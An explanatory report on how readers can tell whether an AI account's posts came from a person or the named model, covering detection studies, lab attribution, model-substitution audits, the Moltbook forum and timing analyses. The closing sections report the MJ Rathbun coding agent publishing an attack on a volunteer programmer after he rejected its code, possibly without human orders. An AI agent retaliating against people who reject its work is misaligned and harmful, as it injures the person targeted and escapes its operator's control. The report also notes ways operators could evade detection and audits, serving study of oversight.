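A reader who suspects that a person wrote an AI account's post usually has only the text as evidence. Stylometry is the practice of inferring an author from features of the text, such as word choice, punctuation, structure and content. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used the rates of words such as "upon" to argue that James Madison had written the disputed *Federalist* papers. They had two main candidates and long samples from both, whereas the reader of an AI account may have a single short post that any model, or any person with the password, could have written.

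Software can try to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a text in two ways. Companies such as Pangram Labs train detectors on many texts of known origin, then use them to score new texts on a scale from human to AI. Anyone can also paste the text into a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) and ask who wrote it. This second method worked badly until recently, but by late 2026 it was about as accurate as the best trained detectors.

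### Prose and ideas

The main evidence is a December 2026 preprint, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave 72 models the same prompt and one document at a time, with no web access, writing samples or list of possible authors. The documents came from 24 public datasets of peer reviews, student essays, news, fiction, academic writing and web text. They ran ten models on the whole collection, and the results cover the 36,427 documents that all ten answered. They also ran all 72 models on a sample of 860 documents.

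Each model estimated AI's share of each document's prose and of its ideas on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted 0.5 or more as AI. The prose is the wording, and the ideas are what the author decided to say, including the claims, the events and their order. Either can come from a person or an AI, so there are four kinds of document. The full collection had 11,689 fully human texts, 16,149 fully AI texts, and 8,539 in which an AI had written up, rewritten or polished a person's ideas. Only 50 were stories that people had retold in their own words from an AI's ideas.

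The table gives the percentage of correct judgments on the 860-document sample for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram's trained detector, which judges only prose.

| Kind of document | Fable 5.2, prose | Carbon, prose | Pangram 4.1, prose | Fable 5.2, ideas | Carbon, ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully human | 100.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| AI ideas, human prose | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 62.0 |
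| Fully AI | 96.5 | 96.5 | 96.5 | 89.2 | 93.7 |
| Human ideas, AI prose | 81.2 | 78.6 | not scored | 99.3 | 98.0 |

The prose scores in the last row are probably low partly because the study counts any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose. In the most lightly edited version of one dataset, the model had changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing, so the researchers did not score Pangram on these documents.

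Models have improved quickly. Across the four kinds of document, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged 55% on prose and 54% on ideas, while Fable 5.2 averages 94% and 97%. The datasets are public, so the newer models might have seen the answers in training. The researchers therefore tested two of them on 200 stories that appeared after their training data ended. Accuracy was at most 3.4 points lower than on the older fiction.

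A reader who types "did AI write this?" into a chatbot is unlikely to get the published accuracy. When the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol a bare question, it wrongly attributed human ideas to AI 22.9% of the time. The rate fell to 2.2% when they added definitions and asked it to quote evidence before deciding.

The models often quote specific evidence. One story about a lantern and a firefly ended with a stated moral and the line that the lantern never again "mistook greatness with size". Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to AI, because of the stock plot and the moral, and the prose to a person, because of the grammatical slip. In general, the models treat hedged assertions as a sign of AI prose, and precise factual or technical detail as a sign of human ideas.

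### What a "human" verdict is worth

Detector developers mostly worry about accusing an innocent writer, because a teacher who fails an honest student does more harm than one who misses a cheat. They therefore set a high threshold for labelling a text as AI, which lets some AI texts pass as human. Among 9,687 English texts that the researchers were confident people had written, Pangram 4.1 labelled none as AI and Carbon labelled one.

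Developers of AI-text detectors have tolerated mistaking AI text for human writing, but for an AI account that is the damaging error. The account already presents its posts as a model's, so calling a genuine AI post human accuses the operator of ghostwriting.

Suppose a person wrote 10 of an account's 1,000 posts, and a detector labels every human text correctly but mislabels 3.5% of AI texts as human. Fable 5.2 and Pangram 4.1 both had that miss rate on fully AI documents. The detector would label the 10 human posts and about 35 of the 990 AI posts as human, so only about 22% of the posts labelled human would be a person's.

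The result depends heavily on how common human posts are. If a person wrote a fraction *h* of the posts, the chance that a "human" verdict from this detector is right is

*h* / (*h* + 0.035(1 − *h*)).

That comes to 22% when *h* is 1%, 76% when it is 10% and 92% when it is 30%. A reader can therefore learn a lot from a "human" verdict on a post they already have good reason to doubt, perhaps because it reads like a press release. But scanning the whole account for flagged posts will mostly turn up false alarms.

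An "AI" verdict is much more reliable. If the detector almost never mistakes human writing for AI, an "AI" label is good evidence that a language model wrote the post, unless a person was imitating one.

Counting verdicts across a whole account helps only if a person wrote a fair share of the posts. An account with 1,000 posts, none of them human, would receive 35 "human" verdicts on average, and chance would often shift that count by six in either direction. If 10 of the posts were human, the average would be about 45, which is high but could still be chance. If 100 were human, it would be about 130, far too many to be chance. An investigator would first need to know how often the detector labels the model's posts on this account as human, and could measure that by generating new posts under the disclosed configuration and running the detector on them.

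For *We Analyzed 134 Moltbook Posts*, GPTZero ran the detector it sells on posts from Moltbook, the forum for AI agents. The detector labelled 117 posts AI, seven mixed and eight human, and the company concluded that "there are definitely humans on Moltbook too". That is very likely true, but these numbers only weakly support it. If agents had written all 134 posts and the detector mislabelled 3.5% of them as human, it would label about five posts human on average, and the chance of eight or more would be roughly one in ten. Nobody knows the detector's true error rate on such posts, which are shorter and odder than most test documents.

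The eight posts attracted about 42% of all the comments, which GPTZero took to mean that people were driving the discussion. If so, human posts are more common among popular posts than in the feed as a whole, and a "human" verdict on a popular post deserves more trust. But an agent's post that is unusual enough to be misclassified as human may also be unusual enough to attract comments. GPTZero cautions that this was one small scrape, that a few busy threads can distort the comment figures, and that detection isn't proof of authorship.

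### Dictated posts

Judging whether the ideas are human looks better suited to detecting dictation, because a person who tells the model what to say supplies the ideas and leaves the wording to the model. On texts with human ideas in AI prose, the best models in the study by Desai and colleagues recognised the ideas as human about 96 to 99% of the time and the prose as AI about 77 to 83% of the time. No model released before 2026 came close. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, got both judgments right on a third of such documents in the sample, compared with 81% for Fable 5.2.

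False alarms are also more frequent. The same models wrongly attributed the ideas to a person in roughly 6 to 12% of fully AI texts, and Fable 5.2 did so in 10.8%. If an operator dictated 10 of an account's 1,000 posts, Fable 5.2 would flag about 117 posts, and fewer than 9% of those would be dictated.

Even when a post is correctly judged to contain human ideas, those ideas may not have come from the operator. A chatbot that replies to people picks up claims from their messages, and an agent that summarises a news article repeats what the journalist decided to say. The text alone cannot show whether an idea came from a stranger's public question or from the operator's private instructions.

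The test documents also differ from typical dictation. Most started as complete human texts that a model then rewrote or polished, so they kept much of the person's thinking. An operator who types "complain about being retired" contributes one idea, and the model generates the argument, the examples and the ending. The user who ordered a "heartfelt apology" from Grok contributed about as little. The person's contribution will probably be harder to detect in posts like these.

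If the operator writes a sentence and tells the model to repeat it exactly, a good detector should label the prose human, because the style is the operator's. That label is useful evidence that a person supplied the words, but it does not show that no model was involved. If the operator instead chooses among the model's drafts, judging who wrote the prose or who supplied the ideas will not reveal that choice.

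### Which model?

Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 labs write 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces from the same prompts, then asked five models to name the source of each. On texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, Fable 5.2 named the right lab 99.8% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon about 98%. The other two were much less accurate, with GPT-6.1 Sol at 59% and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 29%.

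The three successful models described the labs' styles in similar terms. OpenAI's GPT models hedge, rely on aphorisms and leave out the comma before "and" in a list. Claude puts spaces around its dashes, treats opposing views charitably and tends to end quietly. Google's Gemini uses many adjectives in a row, mixes curly and straight quotation marks, and invents sources in its news articles. Punctuation was also among the clues in the case of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a volunteer programmer.

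The models did much worse on texts from the other eight labs. Fable 5.2 identified the right lab for 35% of them, Opus 5.5 for 20% and Argon for 12%. Of 75 texts by Grok 4.7, whose maker, xAI, is one of the eight, Fable 5.2 attributed four to xAI, Opus 5.5 one and Argon none. They attributed most of the rest to GPT. One possible reason is distillation, in which a lab trains its model on another model's output. Elon Musk has testified that xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. The same three models attributed to Claude at least 89% of texts by two Chinese open models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

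So the best available detector would probably attribute a genuine Grok post to a different company's model, and a suspicious user could easily mistake this for proof that xAI had switched models. Conversely, if an operator ran Kimi K3 under the name Claude, the detector would probably attribute its posts to Anthropic. When Fable 5.2 answered "Anthropic", it was right only 51% of the time, and when it answered "OpenAI", only 39%, because it also attributed so many texts from elsewhere to these labs. Those percentages depend on the mix of models in the test, but they show that a detector can attribute nearly every Claude text to Anthropic and still often be wrong when it answers "Anthropic".

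Style is more useful for ruling a lab out. Fable 5.2 attributed 99.3% of Claude texts to Anthropic, so if it attributes several long posts from a supposed Claude account to Google, the account's claim is doubtful. However, the 34 models wrote at their default settings, while an AI account normally has a system prompt that sets a personality. Such a prompt can also set the style, as when xAI instructed Grok to reply "just like a human." It is uncertain how well the labs' stylistic habits survive these prompts.

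Fable 5.2 identified the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, and Opus 5.5 for none. They usually named an older model from the same lab. They did better on three models released before mid-2025, with Fable 5.2 right 64% of the time and Opus 5.5 about half the time. This is probably because a detector learns a model's habits from its writing online, which takes time to accumulate. Future detectors may be able to trace an archived post to a version that nobody can recognise today, but that won't help a reader who wants to know now whether an operator has quietly changed models.

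Of the five claims about a post, style can support the claim that a language model wrote it quite well. It can support the claim that the named model wrote it only by identifying the lab, and only for some labs. It can hardly ever support a claim about the version. Claims about the rest of the disclosed configuration are even harder to support, because different system prompts and sampling settings can produce the same sentence.

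### Which person?

If a person wrote the post, the text may identify them. Desai and colleagues tested this on 15,136 unpublished peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 55% of them from the text alone. In a test on recent Reddit comments, it identified the username for 31%.

A model is more likely to identify a writer when it has probably seen more of that person's writing. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% of those by users with none. The researchers also asked it to rate its familiarity with each ICML reviewer's name from 0 to 3. It identified who wrote 76% of the reviews by people whose names it rated 3, and none of those by people whose names it rated 0.

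The writing in an AI account's posts could point to a particular member of staff. People who run such accounts often post a lot under their own names, which makes them easier to recognise. An investigator may also have a list of everyone with access. When the researchers gave Fable 5.2 the public list of 3,672 ICML reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%, even though some of the true authors weren't on the list. A list of a company's social media team would be far shorter.

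Because the prompt required an answer from the short list, a model will pick someone on it even when an outsider wrote the text. The models also gave names when asked for the human author of public peer reviews that Pangram had labelled AI, and only 1 to 4% of those names were correct. An investigator who doesn't check whether a person wrote the post could accuse an employee of writing something that came from a model.

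The model's stated confidence helps somewhat in judging an attribution. Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it reported confidence of at least 25%, and only 0.3% of its answers were both wrong and given with at least 80% confidence. But a model can also imitate a person's style. The researchers had Opus 5.5 write comments in the style of Reddit users, given only a username and a forum. For 45% of the 166 users it knew well and could identify from real comments, it attributed at least one of its own imitations to the real user. Peer reviews are also long and written by one person, whereas several people may edit a corporate statement before it goes out. A name the model suggests is a reason to check log-in records or ask the person, but it isn't enough for a public accusation.

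### Short posts and imitation

These results come mostly from long texts. The documents in the main test averaged 751 words, while an ordinary post on X has room for 280 characters, or around 45 words. Shorter texts contain fewer clues. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. In the test of naming labs, only 29 texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were under 500 words. The three best detectors made one error between them on those texts, but 29 texts of a few hundred words are weak evidence about a 45-word post. The style of a reply as short as "We fixed a bug" could not show whether Grok or an employee wrote it.

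The human texts in these tests also came from people with no reason to sound like a machine, whereas someone secretly writing for an AI account has a reason to, and can imitate the account's earlier posts. The detectors' near-zero rate of labeling human writing as AI may not hold when a person deliberately imitates a model. More generally, people who try to evade detection can do so.

Theorists disagree about how accurate detection from text could become. They usually start with the total variation distance between two sources of text, which is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the absolute difference between the probabilities that each source produces that text. The distance is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. When the two sources are equally likely, no detector can be right more often than (1 + distance)/2. At a distance of 0.1, the best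 possible detector is right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

In *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text*, Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026) review earlier work which found that the difference between human and machine writing can become weak in a single text. They also cite other researchers who showed that small differences add up over many independent samples. For example, if a detector is right on 55% of posts and one source wrote all 400 posts on an account, the majority verdict will be right over 97% of the time. They then prove that, under certain assumptions about how people write, machine text can in principle come as close as desired to a particular person's writing, which would remove the advantage of having many posts.

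The proof concerns what is possible under its assumptions, and the measurements show that current models writing normally are still far from that point. Detection has been getting easier, since more capable models tend to be better at recognising AI writing. But neither side's argument helps much with AI accounts. The argument from many samples works when a single source wrote everything, but a person who takes over an account for one important post leaves only one sample. Some providers could make detection easier by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, to their models' output.

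### Comparing the account with the model

If an account answers questions, an investigator can put the same questions to it and to the named model, then test whether both sets of answers could have come from one source, instead of relying on general impressions of style. Researchers developed these tests for customers who suspect that a provider is selling them a cheaper model than it advertises.

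*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes an early version of this test. The tester collects a sample of answers from each source, then compares pairs of answers to the same question by counting the positions where both have the same character or token. The test statistic is the average number of matching positions within the first sample, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between samples. If both samples come from the same model, this should be close to zero. If answers match in 12 positions on average within each sample but in only 9 between samples, the statistic is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To check whether 6 is more than chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and recalculate the statistic each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

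With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test caught a typical alteration, such as lower numerical precision or a watermark, about three times in four (median power 77.4%). It detected most swaps to a different model every time. Gao and colleagues then examined 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those from Meta's released weights.

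Honest providers can get different answers from the same model because they choose their own temperature and add their own system prompts. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran the 2024 test on honest services with various role prompts, temperatures and retrieved documents, and it raised a false alarm in 29 of 30 trials. This is a serious problem for testing AI accounts, because nearly all of them have a personality prompt and a memory that the tester cannot copy exactly.

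*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reduced the number of answers needed from the suspect service to one per prompt. For each prompt, the tester generates many answers, typically 100, with a local copy of the model and ranks the suspect answer among them by a score based on the model's probabilities. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. If the suspect answers keep ranking near one end, the service differs from the local model in some way.

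*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for legitimate differences in settings. It uses the named model's weights to calculate each token's surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of its probability. It subtracts the average surprisal expected under the model, adds up the differences over all tokens in an answer, and divides by the standard deviation to get the answer's score, *z*. Changing the temperature or system prompt tends to shift the scores of all the answers together, so the test first picks the temperature at which the scores balance around zero, and then counts the answers that still have *z* above 3. A substitute model leaves more of these outliers than the named model does under a range of legitimate settings.

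With 200 requests, *API-TAIL* wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a different model secretly answered 10% of requests, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. In one failure, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on the developer's own platform. Under ordinary user settings, the test never detected this substitute when it answered 10% of requests, and detected it only 7% of the time when it answered a quarter. Even direct comparison can therefore miss a change of version. The test also requires the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on accounts that run on closed models such as Claude or GPT.

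Fang and colleagues avoid that requirement by testing a model on obscure numerical facts at the edge of its knowledge. They keep the questions that the official service answers the same way every time, whether right or wrong. Stable mistakes are especially useful because another model is unlikely to repeat them. The tester then puts these questions to the suspect service and counts the answers that differ. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers differed from its stored ones on 1.3% of questions, compared with 43.8% for one reseller's supposed Sonnet 4.6.

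In tests on 16 services, the method detected all 155 substitutions that could have saved a provider money or trouble, with no false alarms in 16 comparisons without a substitution. It also had no false alarms in 30 trials with varied prompts and settings, which had made the 2024 test fail. Of 28 real services sold by resellers, it flagged seven, six of which claimed to be Claude. A flag shows that a service's answers don't match the official service's, but not why they differ. One check of GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model, cost about $0.67.

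This is the most promising of the tests for AI accounts because it works on closed models and on models with a personality prompt. It needs about 100 to 700 questions per model, and an account that will answer them. Someone could try it on Grok, which replies to strangers on X, but a chatbot that searches the web may look up an obscure fact that the model alone would get wrong. The test cannot be run on an agent that only publishes a blog. An operator who notices hundreds of trivia questions can also make sure that the claimed model answers them, and Fang and colleagues do not claim that the test is secure against an operator who recognises every question.

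None of these methods can detect rare human posts. Even with two rounds of questions, a substitute had to handle between 15 and 55% of requests before Fang and colleagues' method detected it 95% of the time, whereas the person in the earlier example wrote 1% of the posts. That person also chose which posts to write, and would have no reason to step in when a stranger asks for an obscure number. A match shows that the named model was probably answering during the test, but not who wrote last month's post. *DiFR* (2025) points out that these tests check whether answers fit a model's overall distribution, which is a different task from checking one particular output by exact replay.

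## Do timing and account activity give a person away?

The timing of posts can suggest whether a person or a program published them. People sleep and get distracted, so someone typing by hand cannot easily post every four hours for two weeks, or publish two long comments in the same second, as a program can. The largest attempt to identify people by their timing was on Moltbook, the forum for AI agents.

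### How people got onto Moltbook

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on January 28, 2026. It looks much like Reddit, but only agents are supposed to post, comment and vote, and people may only read. Within days its accounts were debating whether they were conscious, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk described the site as "the very early stages of the singularity".

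Agents post on Moltbook by sending requests to the site's programming interface, and a person can send the same requests by hand. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, explains that the site had no way to distinguish an AI from "a human with a script".

Wiz also found a key to Moltbook's database in the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser. Such a key is normally harmless because database rules limit what each user may read or change. Moltbook had not switched those rules on, so the key gave access to everything, including the secret access key of every registered agent. Anyone who found the database key could post as any agent. They could also rewrite existing posts, which Wiz did once as a test, and this still worked after the first repair hid the agents' keys. Moltbook finished the repairs at 1:00 UTC on February 1, about three hours after Wiz made contact.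 The text of any post made before then may not even have come from the account's own operator.

The database listed about 17,000 owners for 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. One owner could register any number of agents with a simple loop, so far fewer people were involved than the number of agents suggested. But the ratio isn't evidence that people typed the posts, since hardly anybody could write for 88 accounts by hand.

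*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that several widely shared screenshots of alarming posts either traced back to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook. The finding comes from Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk.

Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person posing as one wrote a post. Later in February, Moltbook began asking accounts to solve a garbled maths puzzle about lobsters, which a language model can read much faster than a person. But a person can pass the puzzle to a language model. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people got around the site's checks to run large spam campaigns. The check also caught at least one account that was probably genuine. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, notes that Moltbook briefly suspended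 eudaemon_0, one of its busiest agents, for failing to prove that it was an AI.

### Measuring an agent's rhythm

Ning Li of Tsinghua University tried to distinguish agents acting on their own from agents that people were prompting. The method relies on the "heartbeat", the timer that wakes an OpenClaw agent. Moltbook's instructions told agents to leave at least four hours between visits. An agent that nobody prompts should therefore post at fairly even intervals, and a person who tells it to post immediately should create an irregular one.

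Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, or CoV. For each account, it is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean:

CoV = (standard deviation of gaps) / (mean gap).

Dividing by the mean puts fast and slow accounts on the same scale. An account that posts exactly every four hours and one that posts exactly every 30 minutes both have a CoV of 0. Li classified accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced and the rest as mixed.

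The data covered 226,938 posts by 55,932 accounts over 14 days. Li left out comments, because a mention may prompt an agent to reply at any moment, and classified only the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts. Of these, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as mixed. The other 46,094 accounts, 82% of the total, had too few posts to classify.

This measure can miss human prompting. Suppose an agent posts every four hours, and its operator once orders an extra post 12 minutes after a scheduled one. The record might have eight gaps of 4 hours, one of 0.2 hours and one of 3.8 hours. The mean gap is 3.6 hours, the standard deviation is about 1.13 hours, and the CoV is about 0.32. That is below 0.5, so the account still counts as autonomous, although a person ordered one of its 11 posts. The CoV would stay below 0.5 even if the operator did this twice in the same period.

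The table gives the CoV for some other invented patterns.

| Posting pattern | What triggers the posts | CoV | Li's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| One post every 4 hours | Timer | 0 | Autonomous |
| A person's texts, published by scheduling software every 4 hours | Timer | 0 | Autonomous |
| A post every 4 hours, each followed 12 minutes later by one the operator ordered | Timer and person equally | 0.90 | Mixed |
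| A check every 4 hours, with a post after half the checks at random | Timer | 0.71 | Mixed |
| Three posts a minute apart, every 4 hours | Timer | 1.40 | Human-influenced |

The agent that posts after half its checks is the most important case in practice because, according to Li, agents decide on each visit whether to post. If an agent wakes at fixed intervals and posts with probability *p* each time, independently, its CoV is √(1 − *p*). This is below 0.5 only if the agent posts on more than three-quarters of its visits. An agent that posts on fewer visits looks partly human even if no person ever intervenes. Lewis gives other innocent reasons for uneven timing, such as a site limiting how often an agent may connect, a laptop shutting down or an owner running out of credit with the model's provider.

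The method also cannot show which posts a person ordered, because an account's CoV is calculated from its whole record. Timing is at best evidence about what triggered a post. An operator who loads a month of handwritten posts into a scheduler gets a perfect score, while one who types "go and post something" at odd hours gets a bad score, even if the model chooses the subject and every word.

The heartbeat itself has little outside confirmation. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, looked for a four-hour rhythm in 220,461 Moltbook comments from a separate archive. The comments scored 0.03 on a scale from 0 (spread evenly over the four-hour cycle) to 1 (all at the same point in the cycle). This doesn't contradict Li, because thousands of agents could each keep strict time from different starting points, and Li measured posts rather than comments. But the accounts Li classed as autonomous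 posted a median of 11.3 times a day, and one post per four-hour visit would give only six. Many must have followed another schedule or posted more than once per visit.

### Does the shutdown confirm the method?

Li had no list of accounts known to be autonomous or human-prompted, so Li checked the classification against other evidence, including the content of the posts. Li searched them for promotional language, phrases such as "completed" that suggest an assigned task, and forced talk about being an AI. If these signs and irregular timing both came from human prompting, they should tend to occur in the same accounts, but they did not. Cramer's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.04, and a result that small could easily be chance. A comparison with the owners' profiles on X also gave 0.04.

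Li interprets this as a sign that timing and content capture different kinds of human involvement. That is possible, since an operator can tell an account to post advertisements on a strict schedule. The same result would also be likely if one or both measures did not detect people at all.

The case for the method depends on what happened after the security breach. Li writes that Moltbook went offline for 44 hours and reset every agent's access key. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after it came back, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall (Li elsewhere gives the overall share as 54.8%). Li concludes that accounts with people actively behind them returned first, because agents on timers had to wait for an owner to notice the problem and reconnect them.

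Elsewhere in the study, Li explains a different result in the opposite way. Between February 3 and 6, the share of active accounts that counted as autonomous jumped to 47.9%, from 9.2% before the shutdown. Li attributes this to agents on timers, which "required no manual reconfiguration" and so resumed before people did. The two explanations can't both be right about the same reset. If an early return by either people or machines counts as support, the shutdown is a weak test.

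The dates are also doubtful. The study dates the shutdown from 17:35 UTC on January 31 to 13:25 on February 3, which is 68 hours, not 44. Moltbook did go offline for a time, but other records show activity during much of this period. Eziz counted 38,166 posts between the morning of January 31 and the early hours of February 2, and only the first seven of those hours came before Li's shutdown. The same archive has unbroken comments for 63.5 hours from 4:20 on February 2, which covers the last 33 hours of the supposed outage and the supposed restart. Lewis, using another dataset, quotes posts from February 1 and 2.

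If the site was running, there was no common moment of return to study, and if it was down, the long gap in posting distorts the CoV. An agent that posts every four hours, apart from one 68-hour interruption, would have a CoV of 1.78 over 41 gaps, so Li's method would class it as human-influenced. Even a 44-hour interruption gives 1.24. Li describes removing gaps shorter than one second but mentions no correction for the shutdown. Any account that posted before the shutdown and came back in the first six hours after it would have had this long gap in its record, so most of the early returners could have looked irregular even if no person had prompted them.

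Li states in the paper that there were no known examples to check the classification against, and adds in an author's note that the work relied heavily on AI coding tools, took under three weeks, and may still contain errors. The code and derived data are public, but nobody seems to have replicated the classification. At least one later study, *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), did not check whether people were behind the accounts and limited its conclusions to text that looks like an agent's. Researchers could settle the matter by running a few hundred agents, prompting half of them by hand at times of their choosing, and seeing whether they can tell the halves apart by CoV.

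### Who started the viral themes?

Li's most quoted conclusion is that people were behind the posts that made headlines. For each of six themes, Li found the earliest post or comment containing certain keywords, looked up the timing of the account that wrote it, and compared how common the theme was before and after the shutdown. Li counted a theme as human-seeded if that account had a CoV above 1.0 or if the theme became less than half as common after the shutdown.

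| Theme | Timing of first account | Fall after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| "My human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

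Li stresses that no theme began with a clearly autonomous account, but only four of the first accounts could be classified. Only 15.3% of all classified accounts were autonomous, so four picked at random would include no autonomous account about 51% of the time (0.847^4).

The declines in these themes are also weak evidence that people seeded them. References to "my human" fell further than three of the four supposedly human-seeded themes, and Li attributes that phrase to Moltbook's instructions, which invited agents to share something they had helped their human with. A theme can evidently fade that much without people having pushed it. Three-quarters of the 629 accounts that Li classed as autonomous in the first part of the study never posted again, so the topics those agents favored would also have become rarer.

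Li traces the consciousness theme to a single post of January 28 about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, and considers it too sophisticated for an agent without human help. Li doesn't name the account, but the subject matches "Error Correction is Everywhere", a post by an agent named Dominus that Lewis cites. If Li means that post, its account also published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after another comment that same night. No one types that fast, so software was certainly posting for Dominus, whatever its CoV. A person could still have suggested the subject, but irregular timing is poor evidence of that, and current models can easily write such posts.

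This doesn't show that the viral posts were spontaneous. Crustafarianism opened with an announcement that 63 "Prophet seats" remained, which sounds like someone having fun, and people had obvious reasons to promote cryptocurrencies. Li's suspicion may well be correct for several of the themes, but the timing provides little evidence for it.

### What machine speed can show

Lewis looks for the opposite sign, activity too fast or too constant for a person. Lewis argues that regular activity can settle the question, while irregular activity is only evidence. In 11 days, eudaemon_0 published 310 posts and 6,224 comments, or about one comment every two and a half minutes around the clock. Nearly half of those comments came within five seconds of the previous one. The busiest account in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* made 6,384 posts in 15 days, about one every three and a half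 minutes.

This is strong evidence of automation, but Lewis goes too far in saying that such signatures rule out human puppeteering. Two of eudaemon_0's comments, of 704 and 763 characters, appeared less than a thousandth of a second apart. A language model produces text one token at a time, so it could not have written the second comment in that time either, and both must have been ready before the program posted them. The timestamps record when the site received the text, and a program can submit a person's sentences as quickly as a model's. The number of comments makes it very unlikely that a person wrote most of them, but a person could still have written any particular one or told the agent what to argue.

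Timing is better at showing that several accounts have one controller. Li found four accounts that had made 131,399 comments, nearly all on February 5. These made up 32% of all comments collected through that day. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Independent agents would be unlikely to keep commenting on the same posts within seconds of each other, so one operator, or a group working together, was probably running all four. Their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, so a search for copied text might have missed the connection. It still isn't known who or what wrote them, though a script calling a language model is the obvious guess.

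### The record of one agent

An investigator can examine a single account more closely by comparing its timing with its style, its settings and its operator's statements. The best-documented case is MJ Rathbun, the coding agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh in February 2026 after he rejected its code. Shambaugh asked for help with the forensics, and a reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract the agent's activity from GitHub.

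The record shows actions at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours straight, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The agent published the attack eight hours in. In The Shamblog, Shambaugh calls this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time. The activity is certainly good evidence that software was running, since one person could not have kept it up by hand. But an operator who wanted the attack needed to send only one message during those first eight hours, and a private message to the agent would not appear on GitHub. The record therefore makes it much less likely that there was no agent, but it provides almost no evidence about whether somebody gave the agent an order.

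Shambaugh also sorted the activity by time of day, which can reveal when an account's owner sleeps. The method failed because the agent spent much of its time replying to other people, so its busy hours mostly matched those of US GitHub users. The same problem would affect any account that replies to the public.

Like the 59 hours, the writing suggests that the posts came from the model. The agent's posts have the dashes, bold type, headings and short leading questions that readers associate with AI. It published posts of around 1,000 words back to back, with wide research and obvious factual errors, faster than a person could have researched and written them. The operator's later statement on the same blog rambles and has spelling mistakes. It also uses curly apostrophes where the agent's posts use straight ones, which suggests that someone wrote it in a word processor and pasted it in.

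The apostrophes are a clue to who typed the statement, and they make it more believable that the agent's posts came from a different source. But they are easy to fake with find-and-replace. More importantly, if the operator had ordered the attack in one line, it would have had the same straight apostrophes, because the model would still have written it. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog argued that the attack was too different in tone from the agent's earlier posts, and that a person role-playing the character had probably steered it. That suspicion is reasonable, but the agent's tone could also have changed simply because the rejection of its work had put a new subject in its context.

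The agent's personality file could explain the attack without a person having ordered it. OpenClaw's standard file now begins with the statement that the agent is not a chatbot and is "becoming someone". MJ Rathbun's version described the agent as important and added "Your a scientific programming God!" It included instructions to have strong opinions, push back against people who tried to bully it, and support free speech, but also the line "Don't be an asshole." Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was, since it contained no instruction to harm anyone and none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training.

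He considers two possible origins for the file. The operator may have written it much as it stands, which would explain the misspellings. Or the agent may have followed an invitation in the file to rewrite it over time, which would explain the lines that read like a model's. His 75% estimate for autonomous operation covers both possibilities. The copy that the agent posted matches the operator's except that it lacks the last few lines. The match is limited evidence that the file is real, because the operator controlled the blog where both copies appeared and could have invented the file afterward.

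The operator's account is the most direct evidence but also the least reliable. In the statement, which The Shamblog reproduces, the operator describes the agent as a social experiment. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator's only guidance was "you should act more professional". The phrase "I did tell it what to say or how to respond" appears between two denials. The operator almost certainly left out a "not", but is anonymous, so nobody can ask. The operator also waited six days to come forward and kept the agent running throughout.

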